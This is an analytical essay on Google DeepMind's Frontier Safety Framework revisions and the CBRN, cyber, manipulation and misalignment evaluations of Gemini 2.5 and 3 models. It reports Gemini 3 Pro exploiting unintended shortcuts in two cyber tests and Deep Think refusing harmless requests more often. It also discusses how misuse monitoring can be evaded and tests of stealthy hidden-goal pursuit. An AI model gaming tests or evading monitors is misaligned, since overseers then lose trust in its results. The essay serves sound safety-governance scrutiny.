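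It is therefore unclear how much of the change came from the model. Deep Think was plainly more capable in general, and Google chose the red-teaming scenarios partly because of early signs in its regular tests, so the experts were following up real evidence. But if the same 15 people had spent the same effort on Gemini 2.5 Pro, they might have found substantial uplift there too. Google reported no such comparison, although it would have been the obvious way to separate the effect of a better model from that of a better test.

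One of Google's arguments about Gemini 2.5 Pro, that users could already get many of the same outputs from Gemini 2.0, was also weak under Google's own definition. The overlap means the new model was not much more dangerous than the old one, but the definition's baseline was no generative AI, so any uplift from Gemini 2.0 counted for Gemini 2.5 Pro as well. The relevant comparison was with web searches, and there Google had found only incremental uplift.

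Readers had little chance of checking the earlier finding. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* compared developers' reports with a list of details they should include. For any single chemical or biological test, the Gemini 2.5 Pro report fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria. The highest count for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report was 11 of 23.

### The mitigations at release

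Google described its response in much more detail than it had after the cyber alert. Its specialists identified the bottlenecks in each scenario, which are the steps that are both hard and essential to an attack. Google then added safeguards to the model and the surrounding system to stop the model from helping with those steps. Limits on the number of prompts made it harder to extract information piece by piece.

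Google also monitored use of the model in two stages. Software flagged possible misuse, then human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, looked at the flagged conversations. Google could disable the accounts of people it caught in serious misuse. Red teams also kept attacking the safeguards, including with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions.

Google argued that developing a CBRN weapon takes a long time and would need many exchanges with the model, so the safeguards would have many chances to catch an attacker. The arithmetic is encouraging at first sight. If monitoring flags 5% of an attacker's conversations (an invented figure), the chance of at least one flag in 50 conversations is:

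1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

This assumes that each conversation has an independent chance of being detected. An attacker who finds wording that the software misses may escape detection every time, and one who uses several accounts leaves less of a pattern on each. The monitoring also ran offline, so a flag might come after the attacker had the answer. Protection against the most dangerous steps therefore depended heavily on the safeguards that blocked answers immediately.

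Google did not publish the safety case or any figures on how often these safeguards failed. It reported that Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not attribute this to any particular safeguard.

Google wrote that its protection of the model's weights already matched RAND security level 2, which version 2.0 recommended for this CCL. Google DeepMind had justified this fairly modest level by arguing that low-resourced actors were unlikely to be able to steal the weights. That is probably true, but a more capable thief could steal them and leak them to everyone else.

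Three months later, in its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind wrote that "subsequent analysis" had confirmed that Deep Think did not meet the CCL. It gave no date or evidence for this analysis, and did not say whether the analysis used version 2.0's definition or the new one, which Google had published in September in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025). If the finding is right, Google took more precautions in August than the model required, which was sensible given the risk of mass-casualty weapons.

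### When Google first knew

Google had announced Deep Think in May 2025, two weeks after releasing the 6 May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its blog post *Gemini 2.5*, which shares its main title with the technical report, Google wrote that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and consult safety experts. Only trusted testers would have access until that work was done. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the same explanation in VentureBeat's *Inside Google's AI leap*.

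Google said it ran more tests because the model was "defining the frontier", and the model's high scores in mathematics and coding were enough to justify them. The statement doesn't show that Google had already seen the CBRN problem, though Google may have had an early CBRN result and preferred not to mention it.

The later documents suggest that Google ran the decisive tests after May. In its August post, Google called the released model a significant improvement on the one it had announced in May. In the model card, it said the version it tested differed only slightly from the released one, so the tested version was probably newer than the May one. Google must also have had its main findings some time before 1 August, since it needed them to write the safety case that its council reviewed.

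The finding therefore most likely dates from June or July, though there may have been an earlier warning sign. Google knew about the alert more than seven weeks before it published a new definition of the CBRN level on 22 September, even if the finding came on the latest possible date.

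## Version 3.0: thresholds redefined after two alerts, September 2025

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of the framework on 22 September 2025, 52 days after Google published the Deep Think model card. The new version rewrote Cyber Uplift Level 1 and CBRN Uplift Level 1, the two levels for which Google had reported alerts, and dropped Cyber Autonomy Level 1. The February revision had come before the alert, but this one came after two, which raises the obvious suspicion that Google made the levels harder to reach because its models were getting close.

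It is unclear from the new wording whether that suspicion is right. Some changes lower the thresholds, others raise them, and the effect of the largest change depends on a figure that Google DeepMind has not published.

### The old and new definitions

Both new definitions depend on the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the damage an event would do multiplied by the chance that it happens, so a 1% chance of $100 million in damage is an expected harm of $1 million. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind had defined the cyber level by attackers' costs and the CBRN level by attackers' ability.

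| Part of the definition | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: the help | "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" |
| Cyber: the result | Costs or resources fall by "an order of magnitude or more" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Cyber: the baseline | AI technology and tools of 2024 | No generative AI |
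| CBRN: who gets the help | "a low-resourced actor" | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| CBRN: the help | Significant assistance with "dual-use scientific protocols" | Uplift "in reference scenarios" |
| CBRN: the result | "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| CBRN: the baseline | No generative AI | No generative AI |

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind does not say how much harm counts as severe, in deaths, money or any other measure, and it does not publish the CBRN reference scenarios. It also removed the only number in the cyber definition, a tenfold fall in costs, and the footnote that had explained "high impact". Team members at the research group GovAI later made a similar complaint about version 3.1 in their newsletter, frontierrisk. They found no practical explanation of how severe CBRN harm differs from significant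 harm.

### Two invented models

Suppose that a high-impact cyber attack costs $1 million to carry out without AI, and that the AI tools of 2024 did not change that cost, so the two versions have the same baseline. Suppose also that one attack in five succeeds and that a successful attack does $50 million of damage. The average attempt then does $10 million of damage.

Model A cuts the cost of an attack to $100,000. Only five state-backed teams have the skill to use it this way, and they already had plenty of money. They hold back mainly because they fear retaliation, so together they make only two more attempts a year.

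Model B only halves the cost, to $500,000, but the 300 criminal groups with between $500,000 and $1 million to spend can now each afford one attempt a year.

If *n* is the number of attempts a year, *p* the chance that one succeeds and *d* the damage from a success, with 0 marking the world without the model and 1 the world with it, then:

added expected damage = *n*₁*p*₁*d*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀*d*₀

Neither model changes *p* or *d* here, so only the extra attempts matter. Model A adds 2 × 0.2 × $50 million, or $20 million a year. Model B adds 300 × 0.2 × $50 million, or $3 billion a year.

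The table shows each model's results on the old and new cyber tests, with three possible figures for where severe harm begins.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the cost of an attack | Tenfold | Twofold |
| Added expected damage per year | $20 million | $3 billion |
| Version 2.0 cyber test | Reached | Not reached |
| Version 3.0, severe from $10 million | Reached | Reached |
| Version 3.0, severe from $1 billion | Not reached | Reached |
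| Version 3.0, severe from $5 billion | Not reached | Not reached |

If severe harm begins at $10 million a year, the new test is stricter, because it covers both models and the old one covered only Model A. If it begins at $5 billion, the new test is more lenient and covers neither. If it begins at $1 billion, the new test covers Model B but no longer covers Model A. All three readings fit the published sentence equally well, so the text alone doesn't show whether Google made the test stricter or more lenient.

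A developer that cares about damage should count how many people a model helps, as the new test does. In the example, Model B is far more dangerous than Model A, but under version 2.0 it would have stayed below the cyber uplift level because no single attacker saved enough money.

The drawback is that the answer now depends on facts that are very hard to establish. Nobody has a reliable count of criminal groups with half a million dollars to spend on one attack, and two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. If there are 30 such groups rather than 300, Model B adds $300 million a year and falls below the $1 billion threshold.

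A model can also cross the threshold without changing. If better defences cut the success rate from one in five to one in twenty, Model B adds only $750 million of harm a year, with the same test scores. It is reasonable for a measure of harm to depend on defences, but this makes the safety buffer harder to set, because the test score that corresponds to the critical capability level may now shift as attackers and defenders change.

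Google DeepMind still considers attackers' costs under version 3.0. In the Gemini 3 Pro report of November 2025, it wrote that its cyber tests are meant to show how much the model would cut costs, on average, for people attempting high-impact attacks. Its experts therefore still estimate that reduction, as they did under the old threshold, and then have to judge how much harm the cheaper attacks would cause. Google DeepMind has not published a method for judging that harm.

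The new baseline, taken alone, makes the cyber critical capability level easier to reach. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without generative AI, $400,000 with the tools of 2024 and $100,000 with a new model. Under version 2.0, only the fourfold drop from $400,000 to $100,000 counted, which was too small to reach that level. Under version 3.0, all the harm resulting from the full drop from $1 million counts, including harm that older AI tools had already made possible.

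### Which way the CBRN bar moved

Adding medium-resourced actors makes the CBRN level easier to reach. A group that can pay for a small laboratory and a chemist might not have counted as low-resourced, so a model that helped only such groups could have stayed below the old level.

Replacing ability with expected harm, by contrast, probably makes the threshold harder to reach. Expected harm depends on how much the model adds to the chance of an attack, so a model that multiplies a tiny risk may no longer qualify.

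If a model made would-be attackers eleven times as likely to succeed, the yearly chance of an attack killing 10,000 people might rise from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000. That elevenfold increase could well be "substantial" under version 2.0. The added chance is 1 in 10,000, so the expected harm rises by one death a year.

Whether this model reaches the new level depends on which of two readings of the phrase is right. If the added expected harm must itself be severe, one death a year is surely too little. The other reading only requires the model to add to the expected harm from events that would be severe if they happened. This model would then qualify, but so would one that added a thousandth as much. Under that reading, Google DeepMind must have some minimum in mind, but it does not give one. The difference matters most for CBRN, where attacks are very rare and potentially enormous.

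There are signs that Google saw the change as raising the CBRN threshold. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind had written that it chose its critical capability levels "to be conservative" and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. It cut that sentence from version 3.0. If the old levels were deliberately cautious, tying them more closely to harm would tend to raise them. In the November report, Google DeepMind described the updated framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" when it discussed CBRN, but not when it discussed cyber.

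This evidence makes it more likely than not that the CBRN level became harder to reach in practice. For Cyber Uplift Level 1, the public evidence doesn't favour either answer.

### Changes to levels that had triggered no alert

Version 3.0 has no counterpart to Cyber Autonomy Level 1, which had covered cheap attacks on poorly defended organisations. Google DeepMind did not explain this removal in version 3.0, though it had used a footnote in version 2.0 to explain why it was removing an older category called Autonomy.

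Google had not reported an alert for the autonomy level. On the test suite for that level, Google reported that Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy challenges and all 13 medium ones, but only 3 of the 13 hard ones. Since the model failed most of the hard challenges, there is little sign that Google dropped the level to avoid an imminent finding.

The removal may still have left a gap. Version 2.0's footnote on high-impact attacks covered those on well-defended organisations and critical infrastructure. If Google still uses the term that way, a model could automate 100,000 break-ins at small firms, costing each victim $20,000, and do $2 billion of damage without reaching any cyber level. But Google may now use the term more broadly. The high-impact cases Google DeepMind studied for the Gemini 3 Pro report included ransomware and cyber worms, and worms can spread through many weakly defended machines.

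Google DeepMind also rewrote its two levels for AI research. Previously, a model reached the lower level if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. Version 3.0 requires that the model "has been used" this way, and replaces the dates and the doubling example with "historical rates". This raises the bar, because a model that could speed up AI progress no longer reaches the level until progress has sped up, and a warning system should trigger before then.

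The higher AI research level used to require a model that could fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost. It now requires one that can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. The new threshold is much lower if "any team" means at least one team, but nearly the same if it means every team.

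Google DeepMind's changes therefore went well beyond the two levels with alerts. This is some evidence that it wanted a general overhaul and wasn't just trying to clear the two models that had triggered alerts, although it could have had both motives. It also added a level for a new risk area, harmful manipulation, which covers models able to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind called this level exploratory and defined it with the same phrase about expected harm.

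### What follows an alert under version 3.0

The alert itself changed little. Google DeepMind added that it may define the alert for AI research by what it knows about its own research progress, without using test scores, so outsiders could not anticipate such an alert.

Version 3.0 is more definite than version 2.0 about when Google DeepMind assesses a model. The company now assesses each new frontier model for its first external deployment, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This is an improvement after the confusion over Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose test results came out weeks after the model did. But Google DeepMind also wrote that it does parts of the assessment after deployment, so the rule does not guarantee that all the results exist on release day.

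After an alert, Google DeepMind assesses the model and draws up a response plan, as in version 2.0. If the model remains "quite distant" from the level, the plan may consist of more capability assessments.

A model can reach an alert threshold and still be quite distant from the level that threshold warns about if the buffer is wide, or if the model does well on a test that captures only part of what an attacker needs. Neither version defines "quite distant", so Google DeepMind decides when more testing is enough. For cyber, it did more than test. Google wrote on the Deep Think card in 2025 that it had deployed mitigations and was still testing more often.

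In version 3.0, Google DeepMind kept the sentence about distant models but deleted version 2.0's sentence about putting deployment or development on hold.

In 16 months, the commitment went from "would put on hold", with an alternative, to "may involve" a hold, and then to no mention of a hold. Google can still pause whenever it likes, and the February wording did not require it to. But the framework no longer lists a pause as something Google should consider when a model sets off an alert and the safeguards are not ready.

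Under version 3.0, when a model has reached a misuse level, Google DeepMind may not deploy it externally until the company has accepted a safety case. Google DeepMind wrote that deployment mitigations are necessary "only for external deployment, not further development". Security is a condition for further development too, but Google DeepMind can meet it by judging its existing protection adequate.

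Version 3.0 also dropped version 2.0's requirement that bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan after an alert. The new version has no rule about who approves that plan. It assigns the review of safety cases to "the appropriate governance function", but a model that has reached an alert threshold and not the critical capability level itself doesn't need a safety case.

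### Safety cases and other developers' models

Version 3.0 requires a safety case for any external deployment, whereas version 2.0 required one only before general availability. For the AI research levels, version 3.0 also requires one for large-scale use inside Google, because a model that speeds up or automates research could do serious damage there without being released to the public.

Google had already gone beyond the old rule in August with its safety case for Deep Think. Version 3.0 brought the rule into line with that practice, and the timing fits Google's claim to have learned from using the framework.

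Version 3.0 listed what a safety case for misuse could take into account: how much the safeguards reduce the risk, how likely people are to misuse the model or get around the safeguards, how widely Google will deploy it, how often such misuse has happened, and what other developers' public models can do. Version 2.0 had named only the likelihood and consequences of misuse.

The comparison with other developers, which version 3.1 kept, is the most debatable item on the list. A sound argument for it is that attackers will tend to use the easiest tool available, so strong restrictions on one model achieve little while an equally capable one is open to everybody.

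If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for the industry. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models and one releases its model with poor safeguards. Each of the other four can then argue that its own release adds little risk, and each may be right about its own release. But once all five models are out, attackers would still have four alternatives even if the first company fixed its safeguards.

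Google DeepMind judges whether a model has reached a misuse level by comparing it with a world without generative AI, so rivals' models make no difference at that stage. They can count in the model's favour later, when the company judges whether releasing it is acceptable. Google DeepMind could therefore release a model at a critical capability level with weaker safeguards than the model would need if it were the only one of its kind.

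Google DeepMind had already allowed such comparisons for the security of model weights. In version 2.0, it could adjust its recommended security level if a model was no more capable than other widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 changed this condition to models "that have weaker security applied", so those models can now justify weaker security for Gemini even if they have demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

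In version 3.0, however, Google DeepMind dropped its February warning that whether it adopted the framework's protocols at all "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

### Google's stated reasons

Google announced the new version in a blog post by three executives, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). They wrote that the update drew on work with experts in industry, academia and government, on evolving best practice, and on "lessons learned from implementing previous versions". They did not specify the lessons or mention either alert.

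Flynn and colleagues wrote that the framework should address risks in proportion to their severity, and that they had "sharpened" the definitions of the critical capability levels to identify the threats that deserve the strictest governance and mitigation. They added that Google also applies mitigations before a model reaches a level. This suggests that Google wanted to reserve its strictest process for fewer, more serious cases, which again points to higher thresholds.

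"Sharpened" is a generous word for the new definitions. The old cyber definition included a number, a baseline year and a footnote with examples, and the old AI research definition included a doubling and a set of dates. Version 3.0 dropped all of these. The new levels focus better on harm, which is what matters, but they are harder to measure and much harder for an outsider to check.

In November, Google DeepMind explained the change more clearly, writing that its updated method more directly assesses the additional harm to expect from a model in the real world, whereas it had previously focused mainly on the model's capability "in isolation". This is a respectable reason. A model might explain a laboratory technique very well and still not help anybody carry out an attack, because the hard part is getting the materials or doing the work by hand.

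Before any alert became public, Google DeepMind had also planned to revise the levels. It listed "greater precision in risk modeling" as future work at the end of version 2.0, where it also wrote that there was considerable room to refine the levels and that it might add higher ones in the existing risk areas. This weakens the suspicion that the alerts caused the rewrite, since some revision was coming anyway, but the alerts may still have affected the wording Google chose.

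### How outsiders reacted

Press coverage focused mostly on the additions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* led with the danger that a model might stop people from turning it off or modifying it. It also covered manipulation and noted that OpenAI had dropped persuasiveness as a risk category earlier that year. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for manipulation, including studies with human participants. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* led with manipulation and the wider oversight of internal deployments.

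SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) came closest to describing the changed thresholds. It said, much as Google did, that the company had refined its capability levels to separate routine concerns from the most serious threats. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Axios reported that Google had rewritten the cyber and CBRN levels weeks after announcing that a model might have reached one of them, or that it had deleted the option of a hold.

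The reporters understandably missed this. The blog post opened with manipulation and misalignment, and described the sharper definitions in two sentences near the end without quoting the new cyber or CBRN wording. Google DeepMind listed the earlier versions and their dates at the end of version 3.0 but did not list the changes, so readers had to compare the two editions to find them.

### How the two alerted models fare under the new definitions

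Google has not said whether Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think would reach the alert thresholds under version 3.0. Neither the new framework nor the blog post mentions the two models, and Google did not update their model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists the last update as 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 August for Deep Think. Google did update the cards for two smaller models in the same family, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, four days after version 3.0 came out.

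In a November report, Google DeepMind wrote that Deep Think did not meet the CBRN level and that neither model met the cyber level. It did not specify which version's definitions it had used for either finding. It also did not report whether either model would still set off an alert, which is separate from whether it meets a level.

Google could have asked its specialists to judge the existing results against the new definitions and published the verdicts next to the old ones. This would have taken little extra work, because Google already had the cyber scores for both models and the findings of the 15 experts who had probed Deep Think for CBRN risks. If Deep Think still reached the CBRN alert, Google would have had good evidence that it had not changed the threshold to keep the model below it. If Deep Think no longer reached it, readers would at least have known that the new definition had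 changed the result, and could have asked Google to justify that. Without the comparison, when a later model stays below the CBRN alert, nobody outside Google can tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the new definition.

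## Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro under the new definitions, November 2025 to February 2026

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, two months after version 3.0 of the framework came out. The cyber alert from the Gemini 2.5 models carried over to the new model, but the CBRN alert did not. The table gives the result for each area, taken from Google DeepMind's framework report on the model.

| Area | Main result | Alert threshold | CCL |
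|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and occasionally usable answers, with too little new or complete detail | Not reached | Not reached |
| Cyber | 11 of 12 older hard challenges, 0 of 13 new ones | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | More persuasive than written arguments, no clear gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI research | Better than the Gemini 2.5 models | Not reached | Not reached |
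| Misalignment | 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges, 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Not stated | Not reached |

Google DeepMind treats the misalignment tests as exploratory. They check whether a model can work out facts about its own situation and pursue a hidden goal without raising suspicion.

### The cyber scores

Google DeepMind had already retired its older suite of cyber-offence tests because those tests added little information. It tested Gemini 3 Pro mainly on the 12 hard challenges from the skills benchmark it had introduced for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each challenge covers a single step of an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability.

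Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, but it found unintended shortcuts in two of them. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts, decided that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved, which was the cautious choice. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3*, was more worried by the shortcuts than Google DeepMind was, because the model had in effect hacked two of the hacking tests.

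The table shows the hard challenges over time. Every model in it reached the cyber alert threshold.

| Model | Results published | Hard challenges solved | Attempts at each | New end-to-end attacks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | May 2025 | 4 of 12 | Not given | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to 5 June | Mid-2025 | 6 of 12 | 30 to 50 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 4 of 12 | 50 | Not tested |
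| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 of 12 | 75 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Before testing Deep Think, Google made a few of the challenges more realistic, which also made them harder and lowered the scores of older models. Deep Think's lower score therefore does not show that it was worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In November, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 with a score of 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. More attempts can't explain the lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 100 attempts at each challenge in this comparison. But only Gemini 3 Pro could search the web and use a tool for reading long files, and it could take more than 40 steps per attempt, which was the limit for the other models.

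Google DeepMind acknowledged that the test conditions differed, but argued that measuring the newest model accurately matters more than keeping conditions constant. That is the right priority for a safety test, since attackers will use whatever tools help them. But because the conditions changed, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 6 to 11 came from the model.

### Why Google DeepMind judged the cyber CCL unreached

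Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 3 Pro on a second set of 13 challenges, which it had commissioned from the same outside company. Each one simulates a whole attack, in which the model might have to scout a network, break into one machine, map what lies behind it and then break into another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. Google DeepMind called these results preliminary but relied on them as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

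A model can do very well on single steps and still fail every complete attack. Suppose that on each attempt it has a 10% chance of getting through any one stage. Its chance of solving a one-stage challenge within 75 attempts is:

1 − 0.9^75 ≈ 99.96%

If an attack has four such stages, and the model must get through all of them in a single attempt, its chance per attempt is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. Over 75 attempts that comes to:

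1 − 0.9999^75 ≈ 0.7%

The scores of 11 of 12 and 0 of 13 are compatible, and the second shows that Gemini 3 Pro could not run these attacks alone.

But the CCL concerns uplift, and a human attacker could check the result of each stage and rerun the model until that stage worked. In the example, this takes about 10 attempts per stage, or 40 for the whole attack, if the failed attempts don't alert the target. The attacker would get a great deal of help from a model that scored zero on the end-to-end test.

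Google warned that a low score on its old offence suite could not rule out uplift, and the same caveat applies to the new set. Google DeepMind did not publish how many stages the model completed within each attack, which would be better evidence about uplift than the score of zero. Thirteen challenges is also a small sample, so a model able to solve one in five challenges of this kind would still have about a 5% chance of solving none of them.

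Outside testing gave some support to Google DeepMind's conclusion. The testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at certain tasks, including basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but did less well on harder ones. Google DeepMind did not name the testers or publish figures from their tests.

thezvi thought that Gemini 3 Pro probably did provide substantial uplift for cyberattacks and that Google was downplaying it. He based this partly on Anthropic's recent reports of real attacks involving its own models, which is indirect evidence about Gemini. The published results are too thin to settle the disagreement.

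### Whether the new test moved the threshold

A test that nearly every new model passes can no longer separate dangerous models from less dangerous ones, so Google DeepMind had to replace it at some point. Formally, replacing the test doesn't change the threshold, because the written description of the CCL stays the same.

In practice, though, the threshold is the evidence that the experts would accept as showing a model had reached the CCL, and that evidence did change. Google had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think were below the level because of their failures on the hard challenges. By November it could not argue this for Gemini 3 Pro, which had solved all but one of them. With only the old test, Google DeepMind might have had to record that it could not rule out the CCL, but the new test gave it a reason to rule the level out.

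thezvi complained that Google was dismissing success on the old test by pointing to failure on a new one that it "aren't showing you at all". There is a fair reply. The old challenges cover isolated steps, and linking them together inside a defended network is a real obstacle that they miss. Google DeepMind had also planned for models to outgrow the old set, but it gave no date for commissioning the new one, so it is unclear whether it did so before it had seen Gemini 3 Pro's early scores.

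Google DeepMind changed both the cyber definition and the test within a few months, which complicates the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the change of test would have had much the same effect under either definition. Neither edition of the framework contains a score, so the company can require stronger evidence of danger without editing the framework.

It is harder to say whether this moved the effective threshold closer to the written CCL or further past it. The new test is a correction if the old one exaggerated the danger, but if a model that solves 11 of the 12 hard steps already gives attackers enough help to cause severe harm, the new test fails to detect that danger. Google DeepMind could have avoided much of the suspicion by announcing, before it tested a model, how many of the 13 attacks would count as reaching the CCL. Without such a number, it could respond to a high score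 on this set by commissioning a third, harder set.

### Why the CBRN alert disappeared

Google's August alert for Deep Think did not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind linked this to its updated framework. The evidence suggests that the change came mainly from the new definition rather than from the model or the test.

The least likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro is less capable than Deep Think. It did better on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, with a notable gain on the part about cloning genes. It showed no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about fixing problems in virology experiments. The extra time Deep Think spent on each answer doesn't matter much either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that tests of Gemini 3 Pro in its own Deep Think mode gave results consistent with the main assessment.

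As in August, experts tried to extract dangerous help from the model, but this time Google DeepMind gave them a short summary of what the internet alone provides for each stage of an attack. They found "minimal" uplift over that baseline, whereas the August experts had found substantial uplift in some parts of the process.

Both groups compared the model with the web, so the new definition alone cannot explain this difference. The written summaries may have made the experts stricter about what counted as new information. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable, but the experts discounted them because they added little to what was already online.

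Version 3.0 also raised the standard for reaching the alert threshold, by counting a model's knowledge only so far as it leads to additional expected harm at severe scale. In August, under the earlier definition, Google had triggered the alert for Deep Think because the model had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages". Gemini 3 Pro had at least as much knowledge, by the published scores, but Google DeepMind found that it mostly saved people time and judged that this was not enough to reach the threshold.

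Outside testers reported that the model might save time for technically trained users but gave others minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Version 3.0 had extended the CBRN level to medium-resourced actors, who are more likely to have trained people. Under the wider definition, saving trained users time should therefore have counted for more, but Google DeepMind did not explain how it weighed this benefit.

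Google DeepMind also had new evidence about whether a model's knowledge helps people in a laboratory. Panoplia Laboratories was running a randomised trial, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The trial gave beginners physical laboratory work related to a biological threat, and compared those who had AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with those who had only the internet. This tests real uplift much better than any set of questions. If the models barely helped, Google DeepMind would have good reason to worry less about the knowledge they contain.

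Google DeepMind wrote that it had considered the trial's preliminary results, but it did not publish them. thezvi objected to their not being published and to the reasoning the trial supports. He thinks Google is relying on its models' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by doing, and has no good plan for noticing when a model acquires it. Google DeepMind wrote that it was investing in laboratory trials, which are the obvious way to notice this but are slow compared with the pace of new models.

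The new definition is therefore the best-supported cause, and the changed expert test probably contributed. Running the November test on Deep Think would have shown how much the test change mattered. Google DeepMind kept its CBRN mitigations for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, even though the model did not reach the alert threshold.

### Manipulation and AI research

To test for harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind ran a study with 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques, while the others read flashcards with common arguments. Google DeepMind then compared how far people's opinions moved and whether they would donate money or sign a petition.

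The largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of about 3.6, so the odds of a change were about 3.6 times as high with the chatbot as with flashcards. If 5% of the flashcard group changed their minds, that ratio implies about 16% with the chatbot. If 50% did, it implies 78%. thezvi criticised Google for leaving out the flashcard group's rate, and he was right, because readers cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the model is slightly or extremely persuasive. Google DeepMind reported that the results were not near the alert threshold.

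Google DeepMind tested the models' AI research ability on five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that take a skilled person several hours. A score of 1 means the model matched a reference solution written by a human. Deep Think averaged 0.96 in August, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 in November. Google DeepMind described the November result as "substantially below" the alert threshold, which is above human performance.

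### Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later, while version 3.0 of the framework was still in force. The model was based on Gemini 3 Pro, but its gains were large for a point release. Its score rose from 31.1% to 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and from 56.9% to 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026).

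Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that it had done additional cyber testing on the model because earlier models had passed the alert threshold. It found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and had also reached the alert threshold, but still did not provide the uplift required for the CCL. The company continued to deploy mitigations.

Google DeepMind also tested the model in Deep Think mode. After accounting for the cost of the extra computing power, it found that this mode did considerably worse at cyber tasks than the ordinary mode. The cost matters because an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the cheaper mode. Even with a lot of computing power, the Deep Think results did not suggest greater capability.

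Google DeepMind published no cyber scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had left one hard challenge and 13 complete attacks unsolved, so an "increase in cyber capabilities" could mean anything from a few more successful attempts to several complete attacks. The 3.1 Pro card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which was three months old and covers the earlier model. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* called the card "thin", which is a fair description of its cyber coverage.

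The model stayed below the alert thresholds in every other area. In AI research, its average score rose to 1.27. On one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94. Google DeepMind described the average as "beneath" the alert threshold, dropping the earlier "substantially". That may only be a choice of words, but the average had risen almost three times as much since November as it did from August to November.

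Google DeepMind now reported a result for the misalignment alert threshold, finding that the model had not reached it. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always solved three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but its results on the other challenges were uneven.

### What a repeated alert means for the buffer

By February 2026, four Gemini models released over eleven months had reached the cyber alert threshold. In May 2025 Google had thought a model might reach the cyber CCL within "the next few months", but nine months later it still judged that none had.

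This does not make the first alert a mistake, because it warned of something possible, and an early warning leaves more time to prepare. Eleven months is far longer than the three months between tests that Google DeepMind intended in 2024.

The hard challenges give a rough idea of how wide the buffer was between the alert threshold and the CCL. A model that solved 4 of the 12 had reached the alert threshold, and one that solved 11 had still not reached the CCL. If both thresholds had stayed fixed, the buffer would cover more than half of the test. But Google DeepMind rewrote the CCL during this period and may also have changed the unpublished alert score. Some of the extra time between the alert and the CCL may have come from making the CCL harder to reach.

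The alert also became less informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same finding, although the later model was much more capable. Once the alert is in force, the company can learn whether a new model has reached the CCL only by testing that model. The buffer no longer provides advance notice, but the company should still test carefully and keep the safeguards ready.

A second, higher alert would restore some advance warning, but the tests of November 2025 were badly suited to one. Gemini 3 Pro had only one hard challenge left to solve on the old set, so that set could barely measure further progress. The model had solved nothing on the new set, which could not measure how close it was to its first success. Counting the stages a model completes in each attack would measure this. Google DeepMind changed its rule for updating alerts in April 2026, in version 3.1 of its framework.

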